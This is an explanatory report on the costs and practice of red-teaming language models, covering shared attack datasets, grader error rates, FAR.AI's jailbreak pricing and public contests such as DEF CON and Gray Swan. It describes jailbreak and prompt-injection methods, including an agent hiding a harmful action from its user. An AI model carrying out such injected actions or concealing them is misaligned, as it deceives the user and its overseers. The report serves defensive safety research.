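# Sharing the cost of red-teaming AI models: open datasets, common methods and cooperation between labs

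## What the 2023 post asked for and which costs can be shared

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it to find inputs that make it behave harmfully, so that its developers can fix the flaws. The name comes from military war games, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Red-teaming takes people, computing and time. A lab (here, an organization of any size that develops AI models) that works alone has to provide all of these itself, even if another lab has just done much the same work.

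Suppose, for example, that a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and tells it never to reveal who the murderer is. A tester asks who did it, and the chatbot declines. The tester then asks which characters will be missing from the sequel, and the chatbot replies that the gardener is in prison for life. A grader, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, compares the reply with the rule and marks a success. The publisher's instruction was a safeguard, which is anything meant to stop harmful use of a model, from safety training to filters on inputs and outputs. The question about the sequel was a jailbreak because it got past the safeguard. If the tester tries 20 questions and three work, the attack success rate is 15%. A file of the 20 questions, the replies and the grader's verdicts is a small red-team dataset.

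Anyone who reads the question about the sequel can see what the tester was trying to do. Researchers also attack models with strings that make no sense to a human, such as a run of letters placed before every prompt because it happens to degrade the answers. Both kinds of attack have the same aim, but a program can find meaningless strings by trial and error. A readable attack needs an idea about how the model might fail, and in early 2023 those ideas came mostly from people.

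### The Hugging Face post

On February 24, 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, published a proposal for splitting this work. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models*, by Nazneen Rajani, Nathan Lambert and Lewis Tunstall, explains that an attacker has to imagine possible failures. Nobody can list them all in advance, so the search space is large and searching it takes a lot of resources. A lab could avoid the search by putting a classifier in front of the model and returning a canned reply to any prompt that looks risky, but the model would then be evasive much of the time, including with people who meant no harm.

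The 2023 post makes its request in a list of future directions. It says that red-teaming takes both computing and human labor, and so would go better with shared strategies, open datasets and "possibly collaborating". It asks outright for open methods and data but is more tentative about joint work. Elsewhere, the post argues that companies, universities and governments all have reasons to cooperate on datasets and best practices, and that a structured process for sharing information would let smaller organizations red-team their models before release. It lists three public datasets, notes that none covered attacks through code, and ends with a call to action and the names of six people to contact.

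The full text, also available in OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Hugging Face and DEFCON 31 (August 2023) on Red Teaming ChatGPT*, contains no budget and no plan for who would run the exchange, so it leaves open how much sharing would save. The savings depend on which costs a lab pays once and which recur with every new model.

### Writing attacks and grading replies

The cost of writing attacks looks like the easiest to share, since a finished collection costs almost nothing to copy. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, collected 38,961 handwritten attacks from 324 crowdworkers, most of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk at $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. At that rate, pay for the whole set would have come to roughly $58,000 to $74,000, excluding staff time. The quality was uneven. About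 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some workers kept refilling a single template to earn faster. Ganguli and colleagues called manual work expensive and possibly slow at scale.

Perez, Huang and colleagues had already proposed a remedy for that complaint in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one model write the test questions for another, because the expense of human writers limited both the number and the variety of tests. Prices have since fallen a long way. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) spent $116 and about 15 hours on a fully automated search that produced two sets of 200 attacks, and then $1 to $3 on each further model they tested. A heavier search in *AgenticRed* (2026) cost $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for five days' rental of three graphics processors (GPUs). These figures cover only running costs and leave out the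 researchers' work in building the software, which is the part another lab would most like to borrow.

Only part of the grading work can be shared. A lab can write its marking rules and check its grader against human judgment once, and others can reuse both. The verdicts can't be reused, because a new model gives new replies that somebody has to grade. In the work by Gautam and colleagues, grading took 54% to 72% of the spending.

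The reusable part is not easy to get right either. Reviewers might disagree, for example, about whether it would be a leak if the publisher's chatbot said only that the gardener was "unavailable" for the sequel. When Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to re-rate a sample of attacks on the original scale of 0 to 4, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49. Two labs that pool attacks but keep separate marking rules could therefore report quite different success rates for the same replies.

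### FAR.AI's price per jailbreak

The clearest recent figures for running attacks come from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. In July 2026 it launched the AI Security Leaderboard, which compares the safeguards of leading models under the same test. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). They assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of which they adapted from public sources, and ran 1,000 random combinations against each of the four models.

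| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Average cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

Multiplying out the first two rows gives about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, which is the price of running a large ready-made set of attacks on one model. When an experienced red-teamer picked 500 combinations by hand, the counts rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini and stayed at zero for the other two models.

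The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI cautioned in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that they measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. The same announcement overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area. The full report records no universal jailbreak in biology for that model.

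Building the toolkit took a lot of work, nearly all of which a second lab could reuse. Outside experts rated the 180 more technical of the 360 test requests, and five staff members labeled 600 replies to check the automatic grader. The grader's labels matched theirs on 89% of the replies. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies, so its jailbreak counts are more likely too low than too high.

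It could reuse the testing procedure as well, and that may be worth as much as the data. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. Even the 1,500 that Timm and colleagues chose would have needed 2.16 million attempts to cover every request on four models, which they judged prohibitively expensive. So they tried each combination on a few requests first and dropped the failures. They also estimated what this saves an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak:

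cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt. The attacker tries each combination on 8 requests, and a share s of the combinations does well enough to get a full check on 103 requests. N is the number of combinations available, W is the number expected to pass both stages, and R is a penalty (1 or more) for successes that are near-copies of each other. If nothing passes, W is zero and the cost is infinite, so Timm and colleagues set W at about 3, the 95% upper confidence limit when there are no successes. This gives the "over $14,200" in the table. In the chemical area, the quick first stage cuts the estimated price from $719 to $102 for Grok and from about $3,300 to $307 for Gemini.

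### Adaptive attacks and the overhead of sharing

Everything in FAR.AI's test was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which are developed against one particular model and its safeguards and changed in response to what the model does. They did so because each adaptive attack needs its own search against the live model, which is practical for a handful of requests but not for hundreds. They also noted that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to make little progress. A lab with strong safeguards therefore learns most from adaptive attacks, which are also the hardest kind to share.

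Anthropic's spending gives an idea of the scale. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), 405 people were invited to attack a new set of filters. About 183 took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties. That is about $20 an hour, which is low for skilled work, but bounties pay for results rather than time. Anthropic then changed the filters and had to test them again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the newest version, with top bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. Attackers had needed 27 hours on average to find each universal jailbreak of the older design, and 100 hours for the only one they found in its first replacement. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies described a similar increase, from 10 minutes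 to 7 hours within six months for some models.

Automation doesn't eliminate this cost. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At the $1.40 to $2.80 an hour implied by the *AgenticRed* bill, that would be very roughly $1 million to $2 million, though the chips differ. For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. The old jailbreaks were still useful, but only for checking that known vulnerabilities remained fixed.

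Sharing also takes work and carries risks. Before releasing its 2022 data, Anthropic had to find and filter out possible personal information, and Ganguli and colleagues had to weigh the risk that someone would use the attacks to train a more harmful model. They also wrote that most organizations have strong reasons not to share, since the results can embarrass them. FAR.AI redacted its public report, sent the full version to the companies before publication, and now handles requests for access from governments, labs and established researchers. Lawyers may also have to settle who can use what. A standing body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit for exchanging safety information, can spread some of the setup work over many exchanges, but hosting the data and checking applicants continue for as long as the data is available.

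### What pooling would save

These numbers are invented, but the published figures make them plausible. Suppose five labs each spend $200,000 on collecting and grading attacks, $5,000 on running them against their own model (including automatic grading of the new replies) and $50,000 on adaptive attacks. Together they spend $1,275,000. If they instead build one shared collection, it costs $200,000 plus $60,000 for legal work, redaction and hosting. Each lab still pays $55,000 for its own runs and adaptive attacks, so the total falls to $535,000, a saving of 58%.

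That assumes the shared attacks suit every model. If each lab has to redo half the collection, the five labs together spend another $500,000 and the saving shrinks to 19%. In general, when n labs share a collection that costs C, with overhead H, and each must redo a fraction r of it, pooling saves (n − 1)C − H − nrC. With these numbers, the saving disappears once each lab has to redo 74%.

A sixth, small lab could join by either using the collection for free or paying one-sixth of the $260,000.

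| Arrangement | Five labs together | Saving | Sixth lab, free access | Sixth lab, equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab works alone | $1,275,000 | none | $255,000 | $255,000 |
| Labs pool the collection | $535,000 | 58% | $55,000 | about $98,000 |
| Labs pool it, then each redoes half | $1,035,000 | 19% | $155,000 | about $198,000 |

The savings from sharing depend mainly on how much a lab would have to redo, and the evidence on that differs between labs. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, but they found that the underlying mechanism still works once someone rebuilds it in a new form. Some of their building blocks worked on both weaker models and in several areas, while others worked only in isolated cases. None of the combinations reached the threshold on the two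 strongest models. Even so, redoing half a collection could cost less than half the original price. If software can produce a few hundred new attacks for about $116, the expensive parts to share are the expert-checked requests, the marking rules and the tested grader, which all remain usable after a company patches a prompt.

The percentage also overstates the share the largest labs would save, because $50,000 for adaptive attacks is far below what OpenAI's computing hours suggest. If the figure is $500,000 per lab, pooling still saves $740,000 when the attacks fit, but that is only 21% of the total. The small lab may have no budget for adaptive attacks at all, in which case free access cuts its bill to the $5,000 for running the collection. It probably hasn't patched its models against the well-known attacks either, so replaying them is likely to turn up real flaws, as FAR.AI's cheap random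 search did in two of the four models it tested.

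## Publishing and reusing attack datasets and testing tools

A small lab that wants to replay known attacks first has to find a collection of them. In February 2023, the Hugging Face post listed three public collections, from AI2 (the Allen Institute for AI), Meta and Anthropic. The collections had little in common.

AI2's *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) contains few attacks. It is a set of the opening words of 100,000 sentences from web pages, about 22,000 of them toxic, and testers look at how a model continues each one. Meta's *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) asked crowdworkers to chat with bots for 14 turns and try to goad them into unsafe replies. The resulting dataset has 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the crowdworkers wrote two-thirds of those.

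Anthropic used a more elaborate design to collect its 38,961 attacks. Each attacker wrote a plan and then talked to a model that Ganguli and colleagues had assigned at random from three sizes and four types, one of which had no safeguards. At every turn the attacker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave twice as many chances to catch a failure, and Anthropic could train a scoring model on the choices.

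Ganguli and colleagues published the data partly to encourage openness and partly because few others could afford to collect it. They estimated the full cost, including engineering and computing, at no less than ten times the crowdworkers' pay.

### Defining harm and collecting attempts

Because Anthropic didn't define "harmful" for its attackers, they found things nobody had asked for, such as subtle ways of drawing out misinformation. But the team saw no attacks involving code, even though the models had learned some Python. A fixed list of harms prevents such gaps only in the categories its writers think to include.

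Some dataset builders still set their categories before testing, while others derive them from the data. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 12 of whom had built their own red-team datasets and 10 of whom had reused existing ones. One had fixed 22 categories before testing began, while another read real conversations and then sorted them into six groups. Both methods depend on the builder's judgment. One interviewee concentrated on illegal advice because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

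Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study describes academic practice better than practice at large labs.

People, models or both can write the attempts. Perez and colleagues found that their machine-written questions compared well with Meta's human-written ones in variety and difficulty. One interviewee used a model to cover many topics and people to supply subtler cases.

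Most datasets are in English, which makes them less useful for testing models in other languages. Another interviewee asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use harms eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one told the user not to worry. A lab that translates an English dataset therefore has to grade the replies again in each language.

### Filling the gap in code attacks

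The missing code dataset came within a year, when Meta published *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) in December 2023 with 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. By May 2026, Young and Moody had reviewed thirteen public collections that test whether models refuse to write malicious code, in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). Some are general collections with a portion on code. AdvBench, for instance, has 520 harmful requests, 129 of which Young and Moody classed as requests for working code.

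*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) went further and tested agents, which can run code as well as write it. The team started with 25 risky scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive file, and had language models write variations. The models sometimes refused, so the team had to jailbreak them to get the test data. After checking the results by hand, the team kept 30 Python cases for each scenario. It then translated the cases for 20 of the scenarios into Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer, and phrased every case in three ways, for a total of 4,050 tests. Another 160 prompts ask an agent to write malware.

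A successor, JAWS-Bench (2025), gives agents unfinished malicious programs to complete. According to Young and Moody, its attacks succeeded about 71% of the time on single files and 75% on larger projects.

These five releases show how much the kinds of data and the terms of use vary:

| Dataset | What it contains | How the makers got it | License and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (Zou and colleagues, 2023) | 520 short harmful requests | Generated them with a model from a few hand-written examples | MIT, open |
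| RedCode (Guo and colleagues, 2024) | 4,210 tests for code agents | Expanded hand-written cases with models | CC BY 4.0, open |
| JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues, 2024) | 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart | Combined new and borrowed items | MIT, open |
| CySecBench (Wahréus and colleagues, 2025) | 12,662 cybersecurity requests | Generated them with models | CC BY 4.0, open |
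| MOCHA (Wahed and colleagues, 2025) | Over 10,000 coding attacks, many spread over several turns | Generated them with models, with spot checks by people | CC BY-NC 4.0, gated; training data on request |

Labs now have plenty of code attacks, but results from different collections are hard to compare. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) points out that refusing to write a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types) is different from refusing to explain how keyloggers work. A collection that mixes the two kinds of request gives one refusal rate for both. In unpublished tests of 13 coding models, Young and Moody found that every model refused requests for explanations more often than requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The same model could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on the mix. The collections also contain few attacks on hardware, the software built into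 devices or the supply chains that deliver software.

### Grading the replies

Xu and colleagues had three more people check each label, which is slow but catches careless work. Guo and colleagues ran each of their 4,050 tests in an isolated environment, then used a script instead of anyone's opinion to check what happened, for example whether a file had been deleted. Any lab can reuse such a script and get the same result from the same evidence, but somebody has to write one for each case, and it only works when the harm leaves a trace that a computer can check.

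Most other datasets need a person or a model to judge the text. None of the thirteen collections in Young and Moody's review reports a standard measure of how well the graders agreed on refusals. MalwareBench did compare model graders with experts on 300 replies. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B about 69%.

Even a much better grader can overstate the attack success rate when few attacks succeed. Suppose a lab replays 1,000 attacks and 20 succeed. Its grader catches 90% of the successes (18) and wrongly flags 3% of the 980 failures (about 29). The lab would report about 47 successes, a rate of 4.7%, when the true rate is 2%.

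The same calculation works with the error rates of real graders. The grader below is from version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared AI tests.

| Grader | Successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | Successes reported | Real ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 3% | about 47 | 18 |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | 76.4% | 2.3% | about 38 | about 15 |
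| MLCommons, version 0.5 | 82.9% | 29.7% | about 308 | about 17 |

If 400 of the 1,000 attacks had succeeded, the hypothetical grader would have reported 378 successes, 360 of them real. Its reported successes are less reliable when the model resists more attacks. If the model had resisted all 1,000, the grader would still have reported 30 successes, all of them false.

A lab that knows its grader's error rates can correct the total:

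true successes ≈ (reported successes − f × N) ÷ (p − f)

Here N is the number of attacks, p is the share of successes the grader catches and f is the share of failures it wrongly flags. With 47 reported successes, the formula gives 19.5, close to the true 20. The formula doesn't identify which successes are real, and the error rates may change with a new model. A person who read only the 47 flagged replies, instead of all 1,000, would find the 18 real successes but not the two the grader missed.

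### Cleaning, releasing and documenting the data

Anthropic's attackers made 916 attempts to get personal information out of the models. Ganguli and colleagues searched the data for patterns such as phone numbers and addresses and removed every conversation that matched. The models had made up some of the details, but checking each one would have been hard. An automatic search takes little effort and errs on the side of caution, though it can delete harmless conversations and miss personal information in unusual formats.

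Labs face a harder choice about whether to publish dangerous replies. Publishing the prompts alone avoids spreading harmful instructions, but it stops anyone else from checking the lab's grading.

Open access matters most to people who could never pay for red-teaming themselves, but it also carries a risk of misuse. Ganguli and colleagues had to weigh that risk in considering whether to publish their attack dataset. They consulted academics and representatives of three companies, and still felt they were deciding "in a vacuum".

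MOCHA uses gated access, which means that users must apply or accept conditions to get the data. The test items are gated, and the training data is available only on request. (Young and Moody write in their introduction that none of the thirteen collections uses gated access, but their entry on MOCHA contradicts this.) Gating lets the makers turn people away and keep a record of who has the data, but it does little once someone passes on a copy.

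Written terms are a lighter option. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) merges 1,554 requests from four earlier datasets, whose makers were contacted before its release. Its terms forbid training models on it to produce more malicious code. Original makers who ask for an item to be removed are promised a reply within five business days and redaction of the text within 30 days.

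License terms can also limit reuse. MOCHA's license rules out commercial use, which a company testing its own product would have to take seriously. MalwareBench is free to download, but Young and Moody found no explicit license for it, so a cautious legal department might reject it.

Good documentation helps later users avoid repeating old mistakes. Anthropic's release includes a datasheet, which is a set of answers to standard questions about how a dataset was made and what it is suitable for. In it, Anthropic warns that many attacks repeat a template, that the success ratings are subjective and that the collection doesn't cover every harm. Anthropic also says that it hosts the data but won't correct or update it.

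### Open testing tools and shared lists of attacks

Publishing testing software shares attack strategies as well as data, because the software includes the procedure for using the attacks. Garak, an open-source scanner maintained by Nvidia, sends prepared attacks to a model and runs automatic checks on the replies. Garak's *What is red-teaming?* explains that this work is automated because good human attackers, though creative, are scarce and expensive.

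Red Hat, a business software company, offers a toolkit called SDG Hub that automates creating test datasets. It is meant for companies that deploy AI models. Red Hat says most organizations skip this kind of testing or do it by hand when the need arises, but it has a commercial interest in saying so.

Software can also carry out adaptive attacks. Microsoft built *RedCodeAgent* with several universities and the UK AI Security Institute to test code agents this way. It looks up similar attacks that worked before, picks a tool to rewrite the request and sends it to the code agent. Then it checks in an isolated environment whether the harmful action took place. If not, it tries again with another tool or a combination of tools.

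Its attacks succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 55% for plain requests, but took about two minutes each instead of 36 seconds. Four older jailbreak tools, used on their own, succeeded 29% to 55% of the time, no better than plain requests. These tools help a request get past a refusal, but the agent must also write working code, and a garbled request makes that harder. A lab that borrows a tool made for chatbots should therefore compare it with plain requests before trusting the results.

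Shared lists of attacks help labs describe what they have tested. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, point practitioners to risk lists from MLCommons and from two security nonprofits, OWASP and MITRE. They also sort attacks by method, including readable prompts, searches that use a model's internal numbers, and tampering with the documents a model consults. A lab can use such a list to see which tests it can run, since outsiders can't see the internal numbers of a closed model.

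Some datasets already build on these lists. Meta took the ten categories in its cyberattack test from MITRE, and about half of RedCode's scenarios come from MITRE's catalog of software weaknesses. Most dataset makers still use their own categories, and Young and Moody needed 22 types of malicious code to cover all thirteen collections.

### Problems with reuse

The people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues often found that a dataset had fewer useful prompts than its size suggested. One said that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails, a popular collection of questions and answers, were rewordings of one another. Another found the same repetition in AdvBench. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another widely used test, because he thought the labels were wrong. A lab that skips such checks can report a precise success rate based on only a handful of different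 attacks.

Reuse can also narrow what a lab looks for. Users of existing datasets mostly adopted the datasets' definitions of harm. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked on single prompts, although several thought longer conversations could expose failures that a single prompt misses.

Grading caused trouble too. One interviewee complained that a model grader scored the same prompt differently on different occasions. Another said OpenAI had cut off his lab's access because the research produced harmful text. Only eight of the 22 reported having people check any of the results. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), the paper behind Microsoft's tool, reports a manual check of malware that a model grader had counted as successful. Most of it was fairly complete, but some was only a fragment or an outline.

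Attacks also become less useful over time. *PurpCode* (2025) ran one of Meta's cyberattack tests on six models, and all scored between 96.8 and 99.7. Developers can still use such a test to check whether a new model has become worse, but they can no longer use it to tell good safeguards from better ones. High scores on fixed tests can also hide weaknesses. RedCodeAgent broke one code agent in 82 of 810 test cases where every other method had failed.

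Test items can also leak into a model's training data. If a lab trains a model on web pages that contain a public test and answers refusing each request, the model may learn to refuse those exact requests but still comply when someone rewords them. Its score would then improve more than its safety. One leak can spoil several tests because datasets share items. For example, 182 of the 464 items in JAWS-Bench come from an older collection, RMCBench, and the prompt bank of 2026 also includes RMCBench items.

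Attacks are often collected so that models can be deliberately trained on them. MOCHA found that training on its data raised refusal rates by up to 36% on its own test and up to 32.4% on tests by others, so the models had learned more than a list of prompts. MOCHA set aside separate items for testing. Without them, a lab can't tell whether a model has learned to resist attacks or only to recognize the ones it was trained on.

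### Keeping the test items private

MLCommons avoids the leakage problem by keeping its attacks secret, so that labs can't prepare for them and criminals can't copy them. Version 0.5 of its benchmark ran 1,200 text prompts on 39 models, and 35 of the models got lower grades under attack than in normal use.

This secrecy prevents other labs from replaying the attacks on their own models, looking for near-duplicates or checking the grader's verdicts. The verdicts need checking because the grader passes some harmful replies and flags many harmless ones. If its error rates are the same with and without an attack, the measured drop in safety is only 53% of the real one. MLCommons itself says the error rates are too high for important decisions. It also withheld the names of the models, so a lab that wants to buy or build on one of them can't look up its results. MLCommons invites outsiders to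 submit new attacks, but they can't download the collection.

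## Running a joint public exercise

Labs can also share the work of attacking their models by opening them to the same crowd at one event. The first large attempt was the Generative Red Team Challenge, held in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the eight labs that supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.

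### Winning the labs back

AI Village, a group of machine-learning and security specialists that meets at DEF CON, had started planning a year earlier. It first considered image generators, then switched to text because disturbing pictures affect people more strongly. The convention's managers hesitated because getting a model to produce hate speech on site would break their code of conduct. They told the group to come back once some labs had agreed to take part.

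AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes how its public exercise nearly failed. A few labs were interested until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and people posted its harmful replies online without warning the company. AI Village offered to coordinate disclosure, but the labs' lawyers and communications staff saw little difference. By the end of January 2023 no lab was interested, and AI Village decided to cancel the exercise.

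Austin Carson, whose organization SeedAI campaigns for wider access to AI, revived the plan with a small trial at the South by Southwest festival in Texas that March. Thirty community college students helped test the format on an open model. A software bug prevented any grading, but the students had fun, and the organizers met a White House science official there. The trial and White House support then helped bring the labs back, though that support also meant that the agreement had to come from the top of each company. AI Village doesn't mention saving money as a motive.

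The organizers also agreed to two conditions. Players wouldn't know whose model they were attacking, and disclosure would wait until six months after the convention, under a process like the one for ordinary software flaws.

The event needed someone to hold the access keys, the codes that let outside software use a model. These had to be special keys, because a lab might block an ordinary one after repeated requests for harmful material. Scale AI, a data company that already stored similar keys and had most of the labs as customers, provided the platform. Relying on one remote platform caused problems during the event, when the convention's congested network disrupted logins. Scale's quick fix put users' email addresses and passwords into web addresses, and the organizers then had to remove the passwords from their security logs.

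### Challenges, grading and the count

Players chose from a board of 21 challenges, each linked to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The challenges included making the model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, or give false information about voting or taxes. Players could also look for a harmful task that the model would do in another language but not in English.

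A second trial, at Howard University in July, tested the grading. Players generated about 10,000 replies in an hour and submitted a few hundred of them. One grader for every five players could keep up, so the 200 laptops at DEF CON would need about 40 graders. One person could do the first sorting, but final verdicts needed several people. AI Village's lead organizer lacked the cultural background to grade some submissions.

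At DEF CON, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations containing 164,208 messages over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and graders accepted 2,702. These counts come from the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*.

The slides also give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 accepted out of 6,384 submissions is 42.3%. The appendix defines a submission as a conversation that a player sends in for grading, and an accepted one as "deemed as successful and submitted for grading", which doesn't explain the difference. The higher rate would be right if graders had ruled on only 5,953 submissions and left 431 undecided, but that is a guess. The stated average of 3.82 conversations per user doesn't match the counts either, which give 7.8. Anyone who cites the event should use the counts and recalculate the rates.

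Players submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so neither acceptance rate is an attack success rate. Accepted submissions made up 15.5% of all conversations.

Based on the conversation lengths, AI Village advised other organizers to limit turns on the easier challenges. A player with one turn per conversation has to think of 12 different attacks, instead of repeating a request for 12 turns until the model fails.

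### What came out of DEF CON 2023

The six-month delay ended in February 2024, and the organizers' report is dated 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its summary. The findings describe models from 2023. The most successful tactics, such as asking for a story or a role play, were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompting. Players who spoke with authority could also get a model to agree with false claims. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* describes one case in which a model wrote about Qatar's large reserves of iron ore, although Qatar isn't a significant iron producer. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the challenge design, concluded that labs should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. The models mostly matched the harmfulness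 of a user's messages and didn't push users further.

The organizers put the conversations on the GitHub page of Humane Intelligence, Chowdhury's nonprofit, and called the dataset "semi-public". The reprinted passages contain no mention of a license, and the replies aren't labeled by lab. Some labs supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra safeguards added around it.

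A reader can still learn which tactics people tried, how they worded them and which ones worked. A lab can replay the opening messages on its own model and count refusals. Later messages are less useful for this because they respond to a different model's replies.

The data can't show which lab's safeguards worked or whether a lab has fixed anything since. Even the overall rate of successful attacks is hard to interpret. Suppose half of the conversations go to a bare research model that fails 30% of the time and half to a filtered product that fails 5% of the time. The pooled failure rate is 17.5%, which is not the rate for either system. If three-quarters of the conversations go to the weaker system, the pooled rate rises to about 24% even though neither system has changed.

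### Smaller and more formal contests

For the 2024 DEF CON event, AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* instead asked for formal flaw reports. A developer can dismiss one bad reply as a fluke, so each report had to contain enough examples to show that the model tended to fail. The developer would accept or reject the report, and independent experts would help settle disputes.

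The only target was a version of AI2's open model OLMo with a filter called WildGuard. A winner describes the setup in *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Because the model was open and its developer was willing, nobody had to hide its name. AI Village promised to publish all the data shortly afterward.

Nearly 500 people took part, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in bounties, according to DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers’ Almanack*. Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, writes there that participants produced better tests for security topics than the existing ones.

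In a competition at the SaTML machine-learning conference in 2024, each team built a defense to stop a model from revealing a secret string, then tried to extract the other teams' strings. This avoided most arguments about grading, because an attacker either had the string or didn't. The organizers released the data and reported in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* that attackers had bypassed every defense at least once. The drawback is that a secret string stands in for only one kind of harm.

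### Gray Swan's contests and tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run public contests regularly since September 2024. The largest of its early contests, held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, had 22 models carry out simulated jobs such as shopping or handling medical records. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break their rules, and about 62,000 of these attempts succeeded. Automated graders judged the attempts first, and the institute's staff handled appeals.

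The UK institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs also contributed money. The $171,800 in prizes comes to less than $3 per successful attack. Gray Swan (2025) said the sponsoring labs would get the full attack dataset, which, taken literally, includes attacks on one another's models. Players didn't know which model they were attacking, and seven models stayed anonymous in the published results at their labs' request.

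The published success rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan first reported 1.5% to 6.5% per chat, depending on the model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) later gave an overall rate of 12.7% per user session. Gray Swan also built a benchmark from 4,700 of the best attacks. It planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, narrower contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply to the user. For most scenarios, a script checked the action and a model judged the reply. Players made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.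 Each player saw a different set of false model names, which reduced bias in the choice of targets. The published results used the real names. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Who | What they get |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The testing software without the attacks, plus 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model |
| Anyone who asks | An evaluation on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks |
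| Participating labs | All attacks on their own models and on models with public weights |
| UK and US government AI institutes | Everything |

The 95 public attacks are about 1% of the successful ones. Dziemian and colleagues picked them because they had failed on every closed model, which makes them fairly safe to publish but of little use to a lab that wants to test a strong model.

The withheld attacks would be more useful. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way around. A small lab with weak safeguards therefore has the most to gain from other labs' attacks, but it gets the fewest under these terms.

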